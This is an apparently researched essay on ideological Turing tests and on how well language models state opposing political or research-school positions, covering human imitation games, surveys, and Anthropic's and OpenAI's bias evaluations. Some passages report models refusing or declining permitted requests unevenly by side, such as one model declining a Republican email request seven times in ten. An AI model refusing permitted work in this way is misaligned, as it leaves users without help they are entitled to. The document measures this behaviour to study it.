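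In the mid-2000s Collins took a test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and another physicist in the field and Collins each answered them by email. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two mistook him for the physicist.

Collins and Evans acknowledge how much the organisers helped the candidate. The organisers banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate. They also edited the answers to remove signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on substance. These seem the right conditions for testing understanding, but the result concerns one exceptional outsider and shows only that passing is possible. Collins and Evans say that passing such a test may be an impossibly high standard for most fieldworkers. They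 recommend that fieldworkers ask which kinds of question they could not answer, and whether those gaps are serious enough to undermine what they say about the group.

By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year and wanted to know how much he had forgotten. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes a more elaborate test with eight new questions and several comparison groups. Markers gave each answer one to four points without seeing who had written it, so the maximum score was 32. The table gives rounded averages.

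| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

Collins scored almost as well as the specialists when the specialists did the marking. The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and one of them had read papers in the field for review committees, but as a group they scored only two points above the social scientists. Years of conversation with specialists evidently helped much more than a degree in a neighbouring subject. Each group had only two or three people, so the exact gaps don't mean much.

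The right-hand column matters most for choosing judges. Social scientists who knew nothing about the field gave everyone about the same mark. Two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern later marked the answers too, and one did hardly better than chance at telling specialists from outsiders. A judge's party made no difference on American politics, but on a technical subject only people close to the field could tell good answers from weak ones. An alignment researcher from another school may be no better able to mark a statement of agent foundations than these physicists were to mark answers about gravitational waves.

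When Collins reviewed the marks, he found that some of his knowledge was out of date. One question was about the purpose of building a detector underground. Collins had answered that it would mainly reduce interference from the shifting gravitational pull of air moved by wind, and he marked the physicists down for disagreeing. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that the wind effect was small and that the serious problem came from tiny ripples in the ground. Missing this change made him a worse judge as well as a worse candidate. The same could happen to any outsider whose contact with a field ended some years ago, including a language model that learned about it from older papers.

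Collins thought he had also lost his sense of whom to take seriously, which the test didn't measure. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field whose claims other physicists had stopped believing, published a paper linking gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. To outsiders it looked like a possible Nobel-winning discovery, and almost twenty years later it still passed the automated screening of the main physics preprint server. Collins saved emails from the first two days after the first real detection in 2015. They came from 45 people, of whom he knew roughly 20, and he reckoned that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. A field's publications don't show which papers its members ignore, so an outsider could easily build a summary of a small school around a paper that nobody in it takes seriously.

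Collins, Evans and their colleagues have run similar games on blindness, religion, sexuality and other differences. Times Higher Education's *The imitation game* gives an example of a question that a straight person posing as gay might have to answer: "What was it like to come out to your parents?" Blind people posing as sighted do much better than sighted people posing as blind. Collins thinks this is because blind people spend their lives immersed in the talk of sighted people, while few sighted people hear much from blind people.

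This is the asymmetry Caplan expected, and it need not conflict with the British results. Being in a minority helps people state the other side's views when the majority's views are heard everywhere and the minority's are hard to come by. Both sides' reasons on veganism, vaccines and Brexit had been in the news for years. Research schools are probably more like the case of blindness, so prosaic researchers would probably state agent foundations less well than its members state the prosaic case, though none of these studies tested that.

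### What arguing the other side does to the writer

Brand and colleagues could not tell whether understanding opponents makes people think better of them or the other way round. Randomly assigning people a side to argue can at least show whether arguing changes them. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) reports such an experiment with 203 people, mostly students at a large American university, on topics such as abortion rights, mask rules and transgender athletes. Some wrote an essay, and others debated for 25 minutes in an anonymous chat. Half of each group argued their own side and half the opposite one. Fellow participants judged who argued best and who was pretending, and writers and debaters had to succeed on both counts to earn the main bonus.

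Arguing the other side moved people towards it. On a five-point scale of agreement, the average shift among those who wrote for the other side was 0.91 immediately afterwards and still 0.73 about two weeks later. For debaters, the figures were 0.61 and 0.50. Writing for one's own side made almost no difference.

Feelings about opponents changed less reliably. Immediately after writing for the other side, about 60% of participants felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, but only 38% did at the follow-up. Among those who debated for the other side, the share started in the mid-40s percent and stayed near half. Gamba and colleagues infer from this that live debate has more lasting effects. The evidence is weak, because only 25 people wrote for the other side and 13 of them answered the follow-up. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to writing or debate. The debates were in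 2023 and 2024, and the writing sessions were later, shortly after the presidential election.

Participants whom the judges found authentic, or whose arguments they preferred, changed their views no more than the rest. Those who managed both changed slightly less at first, though that may be chance. The comparison pools people who argued the other side with people who argued their own, so it is a weak test of whether arguing the other side convincingly changes a person's views. Gamba and colleagues infer that views shift because of the preparation, not the success of the performance.

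If they are right, someone who has a model write the statement may miss the part of the exercise that would have changed them. The model's text is perhaps better than one they could have written, but they haven't spent 25 minutes looking for reasons that a believer would give. This is an inference, because Gamba and colleagues did not compare people who wrote their own statements with people who had a model do it, though a few participants used language models while preparing. Reading a good statement closely might also have some of the same effect.

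The change may not always be worth having, either. People were randomly assigned to argue the other side, so they moved towards a position because they had argued for it, whether or not it was right. A grant reviewer might reasonably prefer not to be swayed this way. But the reviewer still has to judge the model's statement, and Collins, after marking the physicists' answers, thought recognising a right answer takes nearly as much understanding as giving one. Drafting a short statement before reading the model's would at least show the reviewer which parts of the school's case they can't yet explain.

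## What adherents and specialists make of models' statements

A reviewer who relies on a model's statement of a rival school's position assumes that the school's members would accept it. Apparently nobody has yet published a complete ideological Turing test of a language model, in which adherents judge the model's statement alongside their colleagues' statements without knowing who wrote each one. The evidence comes from studies that included only some parts of such a test.

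### Arguments for one side of a political dispute

The closest of these studies is the survey in which Stray and colleagues tested maximum equal approval. They picked 20 policy issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and collected ten questions on each, nearly all from Reddit posts. Two of the ten were neutral, and the other eight leaned for or against the policy, half of them strongly. To get default responses, the researchers had five models answer each of the 200 questions in about 150 words, with no instruction about which side to take. For each question, GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for the policy, an argument against it, and a balanced answer that gave both arguments equal space, bringing the total to 1,600 responses.

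Each of the 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one randomly selected response on each. Each response had only about 19 readers, so the averages over all 20 issues are more reliable than the score of any single text. In the table, 0.75 corresponds to "agree". The columns group people by the side they took on each issue rather than by their self-described politics. Most participants took the conservative side on some issues and the liberal side on others.

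| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

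Of the texts in the survey, the one-sided arguments most resemble entries in an ideological Turing test. Stray and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to argue from the perspective of people who support the policy or people who oppose it, and to present the arguments as facts without attributing them to "supporters". Each side's average rating of the argument for its own position was almost exactly "agree". People on the other side rated the same texts slightly below the middle of the scale, so the arguments weren't platitudes that anybody could accept.

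Liberals and conservatives approved equally of GPT-5.4's arguments for their own side, although its default responses had the widest approval gap of the five models. Asking it for the conservative case raised conservatives' approval by 0.14, while asking for the liberal case raised liberals' approval by only 0.03. On five of the 20 issues, liberals preferred some model's default response to GPT-5.4's argument for their side. A model's default lean is evidently a poor guide to how well it can state the other side on request.

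Participants also had to explain what they liked or disliked, and GPT-5.4-mini sorted the explanations by reason. Some of the praise resembles the thanks that Dennett wanted critics to earn from the people they criticize. For 32% of highly rated one-sided responses, participants said that the text stated their own view accurately, sometimes more clearly than they could have. The figure was 25% for default responses and 16% for balanced ones.

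GPT-5.4 still hasn't passed an ideological Turing test, because participants never rated anything by a human writer. Agreement parity and the comparison of recognition ratings both require scores for genuine statements. In the British study of veganism, vaccines and Brexit, genuine reasons averaged from 0.58 to 0.83, after converting the seven-point scale to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.74 would have been higher than those for genuine reasons on both sides of Brexit, but lower than those on both sides of the vaccine dispute. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so this can't settle how GPT-5.4 compares with people. But 0.74 could be a comfortable pass or a clear failure, depending on how American adherents would have rated each other's statements.

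Participants also knew that a machine had written the responses, because the survey asked them to imagine that an AI had given each one. Between 12% and 16% of the low-rated responses, depending on the type, drew comments expressing a general distrust of AI. The label may therefore have lowered the scores, but there were no unlabelled texts for comparison, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The one-sided texts were also often rebuttals, because for any given side, four of the ten questions on an issue leaned the other way. One question, from a clear supporter of birthright citizenship, asked whether the reader, if forced to flee to another country, would accept that a child born there was forever an outsider. GPT-5.4, arguing for ending birthright citizenship, spent its second paragraph on other ways such a child could become a citizen. Such an answer shows that the model can respond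 to an objection, but it leaves less room for the premises that the side takes for granted.

### Balance, charged questions and complaints

Each side rated the balanced answers about 0.06 lower than the arguments for its own position. The drop was much larger on some issues, with conservatives' approval falling by 26% on abortion and liberals' by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant, rating a balanced answer about school vouchers, objected that the question didn't have two sides.

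When participants rated fairness instead of approval, the drop was at most 2% on average. They rated a text that argued only for their side about as fair as one that argued for both. Partisans seem to readily call advocacy for their own side fair, which is a problem for anyone who plans to ask members of a research school whether a model has stated their view fairly. This is another reason to ask them for a list of omissions before asking for the rating.

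Approval was lower for politically charged questions, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?", and the drop was especially clear for default responses. Asking why anyone still bothers with agent foundations is similarly charged, so a researcher would do better to ask for the school's case in neutral words.

About 8% of the ratings were very low. Participants who gave these ratings most often complained that the response gave only one side. They said this of about 60% of the disliked one-sided texts and, surprisingly, 45% of the disliked balanced ones. Stray and colleagues mention a well-known finding that could explain the second figure: people with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. The next most common complaint was oversimplification, at around 40% for every type of disliked response. Participants rarely complained that a text misrepresented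 an opposing view, doing so for 5% of disliked default and one-sided responses and 1% of disliked balanced ones.

These counts pool people who read their own side's case with people who read their opponents', so they don't show what adherents thought was wrong with a statement of their own view. But a specialist would probably make some of the less common complaints. Readers found that between 12% and 18% of the responses they disliked sounded like canned talking points, and that between 15% and 22% left out context such as enforcement or economics. The 150-word limit surely made both faults more likely. Stray and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning to put them on an equal footing, so the survey may understate what the same models could do with reasoning on and a longer word limit.

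### Perceived slant

A year earlier, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, had asked the simpler question of whether people think a model's answer favours one party. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers by 24 models on 30 political topics head to head and judged which way each one leaned, making 180,126 assessments in total. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats.

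*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and Elon Musk's xAI came second. Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did.

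One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it, because it gives people no second chance. The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and readers saw it as left-leaning. Here the slant rating reflected an omission that death penalty supporters would also have noticed if asked whether the answer included their view.

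The two measures also give different results in other cases. A refusal to answer needn't lean either way, as Stray and colleagues point out, but it states nobody's position. A statement that conservatives accept as their own ought to look strongly slanted to everyone else, so a rater who penalised slant would mark it down even though it represents conservatives well. The slant study also grouped people by party, which is only a rough guide to their views on a particular issue. Some Republicans oppose the death penalty, for example, so asking Republicans as a group about an answer mixes the judgments of people who hold the position it describes with those of people who don't.

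Grok's default responses in the later survey hardly leaned toward either side, scoring 0.60 with one and 0.61 with the other, but both sides were lukewarm about them. On 19 of the 20 issues, another response would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a rerun with models available by late summer 2025. This time people rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, and Gemini was the only one without a noticeable lean. This may differ from Grok's near-equal scores in the survey by Stray and colleagues because the model was newer, because the questions were charged, or because one survey measured slant and the other approval. A verdict on one version of a model under one set of questions shouldn't be assumed to hold for other versions or questions.

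In the same rerun, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a perceived slant higher in quality. This looks inconsistent with the later finding that people approve most of arguments for their own side, but readers may not notice a slant in a text they agree with. If so, some of the answers they praised as unslanted were arguments for their own view. The two studies also presented different material, since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall didn't set out to collect the best case for each side.

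Hall thinks that when a question depends on competing values, a model should set out the main perspectives well enough to pass an ideological Turing test. His surveys instead measure whether users perceive answers as neutral, and he acknowledged to Harrison that such answers may not be factually correct. An answer that hedges on every point could seem neutral to every reader, yet a supporter of either side might find nothing in it that they would have written.

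### Imitating a named person

Specialists can check a statement against what they know of a view, whether or not they hold that view. The best-known experiment of this kind used the views of Dennett, the philosopher whose rules for critics appear above. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without selecting the best ones. Then 425 people tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

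*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports that the 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, compared with 20% for blind guessing. Ordinary participants, who had to pick the answer of a real philosopher, did little better than chance. By the formula for detection rates given earlier, the experts recognised Dennett in about 39% of trials and the blog readers in about 35%. On two of the ten questions, at least one of the model's answers got more of the experts' votes than Dennett's did.

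By the rule for detection tests, the model failed with the experts, who were best placed to judge it, though the researchers had expected them to be right 80% of the time. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the result is interesting today mainly for what it shows about judges. Ordinary participants would have passed a model that experts caught half the time, which fits Collins's finding that outsiders to a field mark its answers badly. But the blog readers almost matched the experts, perhaps because Dennett wrote for a wide audience and they could have come across his views without studying them.

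As in any detection test, an expert could reject an answer for its phrasing alone. The experts did not have to agree with Dennett. A scholar who has spent years criticising him may be an excellent judge of what he thought, so critics could help when a small school has too few members to act as judges.

Imitations of politicians fooled people much more easily. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold et al., 2024) compared answers that politicians and other public figures had given in debates with answers that a model wrote in their names. People who saw one answer at a time rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The effect size was 0.66, which is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly picked imitation would be rated as more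 authentic than a randomly picked real answer about two times in three. The imitations had a larger advantage in coherence (1.25) and relevance (1.23).

When people saw the two answers side by side, the difference in authenticity shrank to 0.22, while the differences in coherence and relevance mostly remained. Giving people a short biography of the speaker had little effect. This suggests that a good part of the apparent authenticity came from polish. Real debaters speak off the cuff, and transcripts include their digressions. The reader of Experimental History who spotted a genuine partisan by the rambling took untidiness as a sign of sincerity, but most people apparently don't. Testers who compare a model's prose with quick answers from busy researchers will have the same problem, so they should give the researchers time to revise.

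*Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) found a similar advantage with an older and much smaller model. Researchers trained LLaMA-2 on polarised social media comments and had people rate its replies alongside human ones. With a suitable prompt, the trained model's replies seemed more credible than the human ones. With the prompt but no extra training, the model scored notably high for provocativeness. A good imitation of how partisans talk online can be a poor guide to why they hold their views, because the comments people post in an argument are often the kind of jibes that Brand and colleagues removed before anyone rated the reasons.

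### Theories, scholars and scientific camps

*Triangles, Justice, and AI* describes a test that uses an altered problem, which is one remedy for memorised answers. The researchers asked models how to make a world of sentient geometric shapes just, according to the philosopher John Rawls or Robert Nozick. They graded the answers roughly as they would grade students' essays, against their own understanding of the two theories, backed by the texts. The models varied, but a few showed what the researchers call "remarkably sophisticated understanding".

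Applying Rawls's theory to triangles is better evidence of understanding than writing fluently about him, because probably few writers have done it and the model has to work out which features of the theory carry over. The researchers regard their grading as only partial evidence of what goes on inside a model. It also falls short of an ideological Turing test, because a political theorist's reading of Nozick can differ from what present-day libertarians take from him. Both philosophers have been standard reading for decades, so a model has had many explanations of their work to learn from.

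Few studies have tried anything similar with working scientists. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) examines scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is. Its main rival, instrumentalism, treats theories as tools for making predictions. An earlier survey had asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate their agreement with 30 statements about the issue from 0 to 100. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had GPT-3.5-turbo impersonate all 535 respondents and fill in the same questionnaire. For a physicist, the prompt gave only the person's field, type of work and experience. For a philosopher, it named the person's camp, such as structural realism, whose supporters trust the mathematical structure of our best theories but not their account of what the universe is made of.

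The model's average rating for a statement typically differed from the human average by 8 or 9 points, which is large compared with the differences between the groups. On a combined score for realism, physicists were 4.3 points more realist than philosophers. The model ranked the two groups correctly but understated the realism of physicists by 7.7 points and that of philosophers by 5.6. Its largest error for philosophers was 21.4 points, on the statement that expresses structural realism.

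People's ratings also varied much more than the model's, with standard deviations 12 to 15 points higher. They often clustered at one end of the scale, while the model's clustered around a middle value. When the model imitated philosophers, it was more consistent than real philosophers in agreeing with realist statements and rejecting instrumentalist ones, or the reverse.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that this was not a Turing test, since it involved no conversation or human judge, but they think a judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart. That seems doubtful, because a judge given a stack of completed questionnaires from each population could look for the stack with fewer extreme ratings and contradictions. The extra consistency is also a problem for somebody trying to learn about a research school, because it amounts to an unannounced steelman. Real members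 hold views that don't quite fit together, and the school may currently be arguing about those inconsistencies.

GPT-3.5 was already old when the study came out, and newer models imitate individuals better in some respects. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) tested whether models could reproduce the work of particular scholars from their research histories. Every model did better with the scholar's own history than with a randomly selected author's, so the models were using something specific to the person. Three senior doctoral students examined 100 papers for each method, one per scholar. They classed at least 89% of the outputs as imitation of the scholar's behaviour, which the paper distinguishes from reproducing the thinking behind it.

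That distinction matters to a grant reviewer because a model can learn from a researcher's papers which topics they return to and which methods they favour, and still be unable to work out what they would object to in a new proposal. The doctoral students' verdict isn't conclusive, though. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they had to infer the scholars' thinking from the outside, when the scholars themselves would have been the natural judges.

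*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examined models that answer as particular people in behavioural experiments. The models could reproduce the average effect in a group but gave little information about which individuals differed from it. Newer models and richer descriptions of the people improved some measures of performance but didn't reliably reduce the number of real people a study needed. Such a method is hard to apply well to a school with a dozen members, because two or three people who differ from the average can make up one of its main branches.

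## Comparing a model's arguments for opposing sides

Ratings by adherents take time, and a small school has few adherents to ask. A faster test uses paired prompts: two matching requests to a model, one from each side of a dispute. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that it weakens healthcare. A grader judges whether the model argued both sides equally well. The grader can be another language model, so a tester can compare more than a thousand pairs without recruiting anyone.

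But the grader compares the answers only with each other, not with what either side believes. A model could therefore treat two views equally by misstating both.

### What AI companies say they want

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says it wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request and to be able to pass the ideological Turing test, "describing each side's views in ways ...". Claude would therefore have to both steelman a position and state it accurately, but the best case for a position may be one that nobody on that side makes, as the minimum-wage example showed.

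Anthropic pursues the aim partly through a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and partly through training that rewards answers for showing certain character traits. Some of the traits Anthropic lists fit the aim awkwardly. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, but a good entry in an ideological Turing test has to sound like one or the other. Another is to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", although a best case ought to be persuasive. The traits are presumably meant for unprompted opinions and campaign material, but training on them could also soften a case that a user explicitly asked for.

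Anthropic says in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that Claude's constitution, the company's published account of how Claude should behave, sets out the principle of treating political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. The company's published scores measure this equal treatment, which is easier to check than whether each side would recognise its own views in the model's arguments.

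OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, the new version keeps objectivity as a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not choose one by guessing what the user prefers. OpenAI quoted a more direct line from an earlier version: "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." That wording may or may not survive, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new document "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

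OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this permissiveness. If the company trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. A researcher who wants a school's own case needs to ask for it explicitly, because the default answer takes no side. None of these OpenAI passages requires that the people who hold a view accept the model's statement of it.

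### Anthropic's method

Anthropic began reporting political bias for each new model with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, at first by a manual version of the method. The automated version that Anthropic published that November works as follows:

1. Write matching requests from opposing political perspectives. Anthropic used 150 topics and 9 types of task, for a total of 1,350 pairs. Some requests ask for an argument or a persuasive essay, and others for a funny story, an assessment of the evidence or the model's opinion.
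2. Send each request to the model on its own, with no earlier conversation.
3. Give the answers to an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against a rubric. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5.
4. Score the answers for even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals.
5. Average the scores, giving every pair the same weight.

The grader scores even-handedness by checking whether both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Anthropic had to decide how much similarity to require. Almost no pair would pass if both answers had to contain "although" in the same place, but a check of length alone would not detect that one answer used more persuasive language.

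The score for opposing perspectives is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side, for example with caveats or a sentence beginning "however". A high score may be welcome in an overview, but it is a drawback in an ideological Turing test, because believers don't usually make their opponents' case while making their own. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines the request.

These were the results in November 2025. The entries marked "under" are upper limits that follow from Anthropic's ranking of the models.

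| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

If the first score is the share of pairs that passed, Claude Opus 4.1 failed about 68 of the 1,350 pairs and Llama 4 failed about 459. Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal.

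The test ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the published score may not apply when a researcher uses Claude through the API without the consumer app's prompt. The test also mostly covered American politics.

### The scores in 2026

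In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "slightly more even-handed on political prompts" than Opus 5.

Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 99% for even-handedness, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a site run by AI models. The article attributes the figure to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), but reports finding no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for it on Anthropic's pages. Without those details, it is unclear whether the rise from 95% reflects a change in the models or in the test. If the test is the same, it has little room left to distinguish good models from better ones.

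The Stochastic Parrot ran 36 pairs of its own. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the graders, passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while Gemini 3.8 Flash passed each model on 35. A sample this small can't confirm a rate of 99%. Even for a model that passes all 36, the same kind of interval that the site used includes true rates as low as 90%.

The site's repeated requests are more informative. Given each version of a request for an email involving a neighbour ten times, GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. If those are the model's true rates, a tester who made each request once would miss the difference about a third of the time, because the model would comply with both or decline both. Testers who want to know how a model treats a particular pair of views should therefore make each request several times.

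### OpenAI's evaluation

A month before Anthropic published its scores, OpenAI described a different kind of test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

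- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than another;
- refusing without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and strongly charged liberal questions produced more than strongly charged conservative ones. From a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of bias.

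This evaluation is a weak test of how well a model can state a view on request. One-sided coverage doesn't count as bias if the user asked for one side, so a strong case and a weak one would get the same score. The questions on a topic also aren't matched requests for opposing sides. For example, one is about the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico, while another is about why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across it. An ideological Turing test would suit the second question, since conservatives could say whether the reasons were theirs, but none of the five categories measures this.

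### How far to trust the grader

Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models score some of the same answers. On even-handedness, the grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar comparison with human graders, agreement was 85%.

These percentages look better than they are because most pairs passed. The six models' scores average 89.5%. Suppose that two graders each pass 89.5% of pairs at random, without reading them. They would still agree 81% of the time:

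$$0.895^2 + 0.105^2 \approx 0.81.$$

A common correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible, so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With these pass rates, the two Claude models would score 0.68, Sonnet and GPT-5 would score 0.57, and the human graders would score 0.20. These scores are only illustrative, because the graders' actual pass rates may have been different. If they are roughly right, though, the human graders agreed only a little more than chance would predict about which pairs were even-handed.

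That doesn't make the models better judges, since two models can agree because both overlook the same omission. Some of the human disagreement may also be informative, because a liberal and a conservative may each notice what is missing from their own side's case. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, partisans rated one-sided arguments for their own position about as fair as balanced answers. Anthropic doesn't report its human graders' politics, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement arose this way.

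Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave the models. For even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's scores had a correlation above 0.99 with Opus 4.1's and 0.86 with GPT-5's. Because there were only six models and one scored far below the rest, a high correlation doesn't show that the graders would rank the top four in the same order.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreements, based on a sample of 250 prompts. The gap between GPT-5's scores and Claude's was largest for Llama 4. People at Anthropic looked at the answers and found that GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which one answer avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. It had also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude had failed these pairs.

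Claude's verdicts seem right by the rubric's standard of helpful answers with similar depth. But some of the difference between the graders may come from how their verdicts were obtained. The Claude grader's score came from the probability it assigned to each possible verdict, while GPT-5 wrote its verdict out, so Anthropic couldn't set exactly the same threshold for both. Anyone who reuses the method should read a sample of the pairs that passed as well as those that failed.

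### Equally poor answers

Suppose the researcher sends a model two requests, one for the case that alignment needs a mathematical theory of agency first, and one for the case that it should proceed with present methods. The model gives these invented answers:

AI systems are becoming more powerful, so researchers need to understand them. A sound theory helps people avoid serious mistakes, and progress may be unreliable without one.

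AI systems are becoming more powerful, so researchers need to test them. Good experiments help people avoid serious mistakes, and progress may be unreliable without them.

The answers are the same length and equally direct, and neither is a refusal, so a grader that looks for differences will find none worth penalising. But the first leaves out the school's doubt that methods developed on today's systems will work on far more capable ones, and the second leaves out the prosaic researchers' expectation that much of what they learn will carry over. Members of either school could agree with every sentence without learning why the other school disagrees with them.

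If each statement's quality is rated from 0 to 1, a pure test of equal treatment depends only on the gap between the two ratings. Two statements rated 0.2 pass, while a much better pair, rated 0.9 and 0.7, may fail. Maximum equal approval guards against this because it also requires high approval. Anthropic's only protection is the requirement that both answers be helpful, and GPT-5's verdicts show how loosely a grader can apply it.

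A researcher therefore learns more when a model's two arguments are uneven than when they match. If the model writes a page for prosaic alignment and two vague sentences for agent foundations, the researcher can tell without consulting anybody that the second answer is inadequate. If the answers are equally detailed, the researcher still doesn't know whether either one is accurate.

Two texts that a grader rates equally good may not be equally persuasive. Anthropic counts arguing more persuasively for one side as bias, but a grader who reads a text can only estimate its effect on readers. To measure the effect, a tester would have to assign readers to the texts at random and record their opinions before and after reading. Even then, one text might change more minds only because its readers held their opinions less firmly.

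### Differences between the sides

In a study by Stray and colleagues, GPT-5.4's conservative and liberal arguments received equally good ratings from the people they were written for. Other studies have found differences between sides, though they measured other things.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's 2026 election. It combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and letters, all in Swedish. Each request came in three versions, which gave the proposal without comment, called it a good idea or called it a bad idea. The models produced 146,350 usable responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each response by the side it took, and a response counted as following its instruction if it argued only or mostly for the requested side.

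| Model | Followed "good idea" requests | Followed "bad idea" requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 98.9% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT Chat Latest | 83.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9% | 97.5% |

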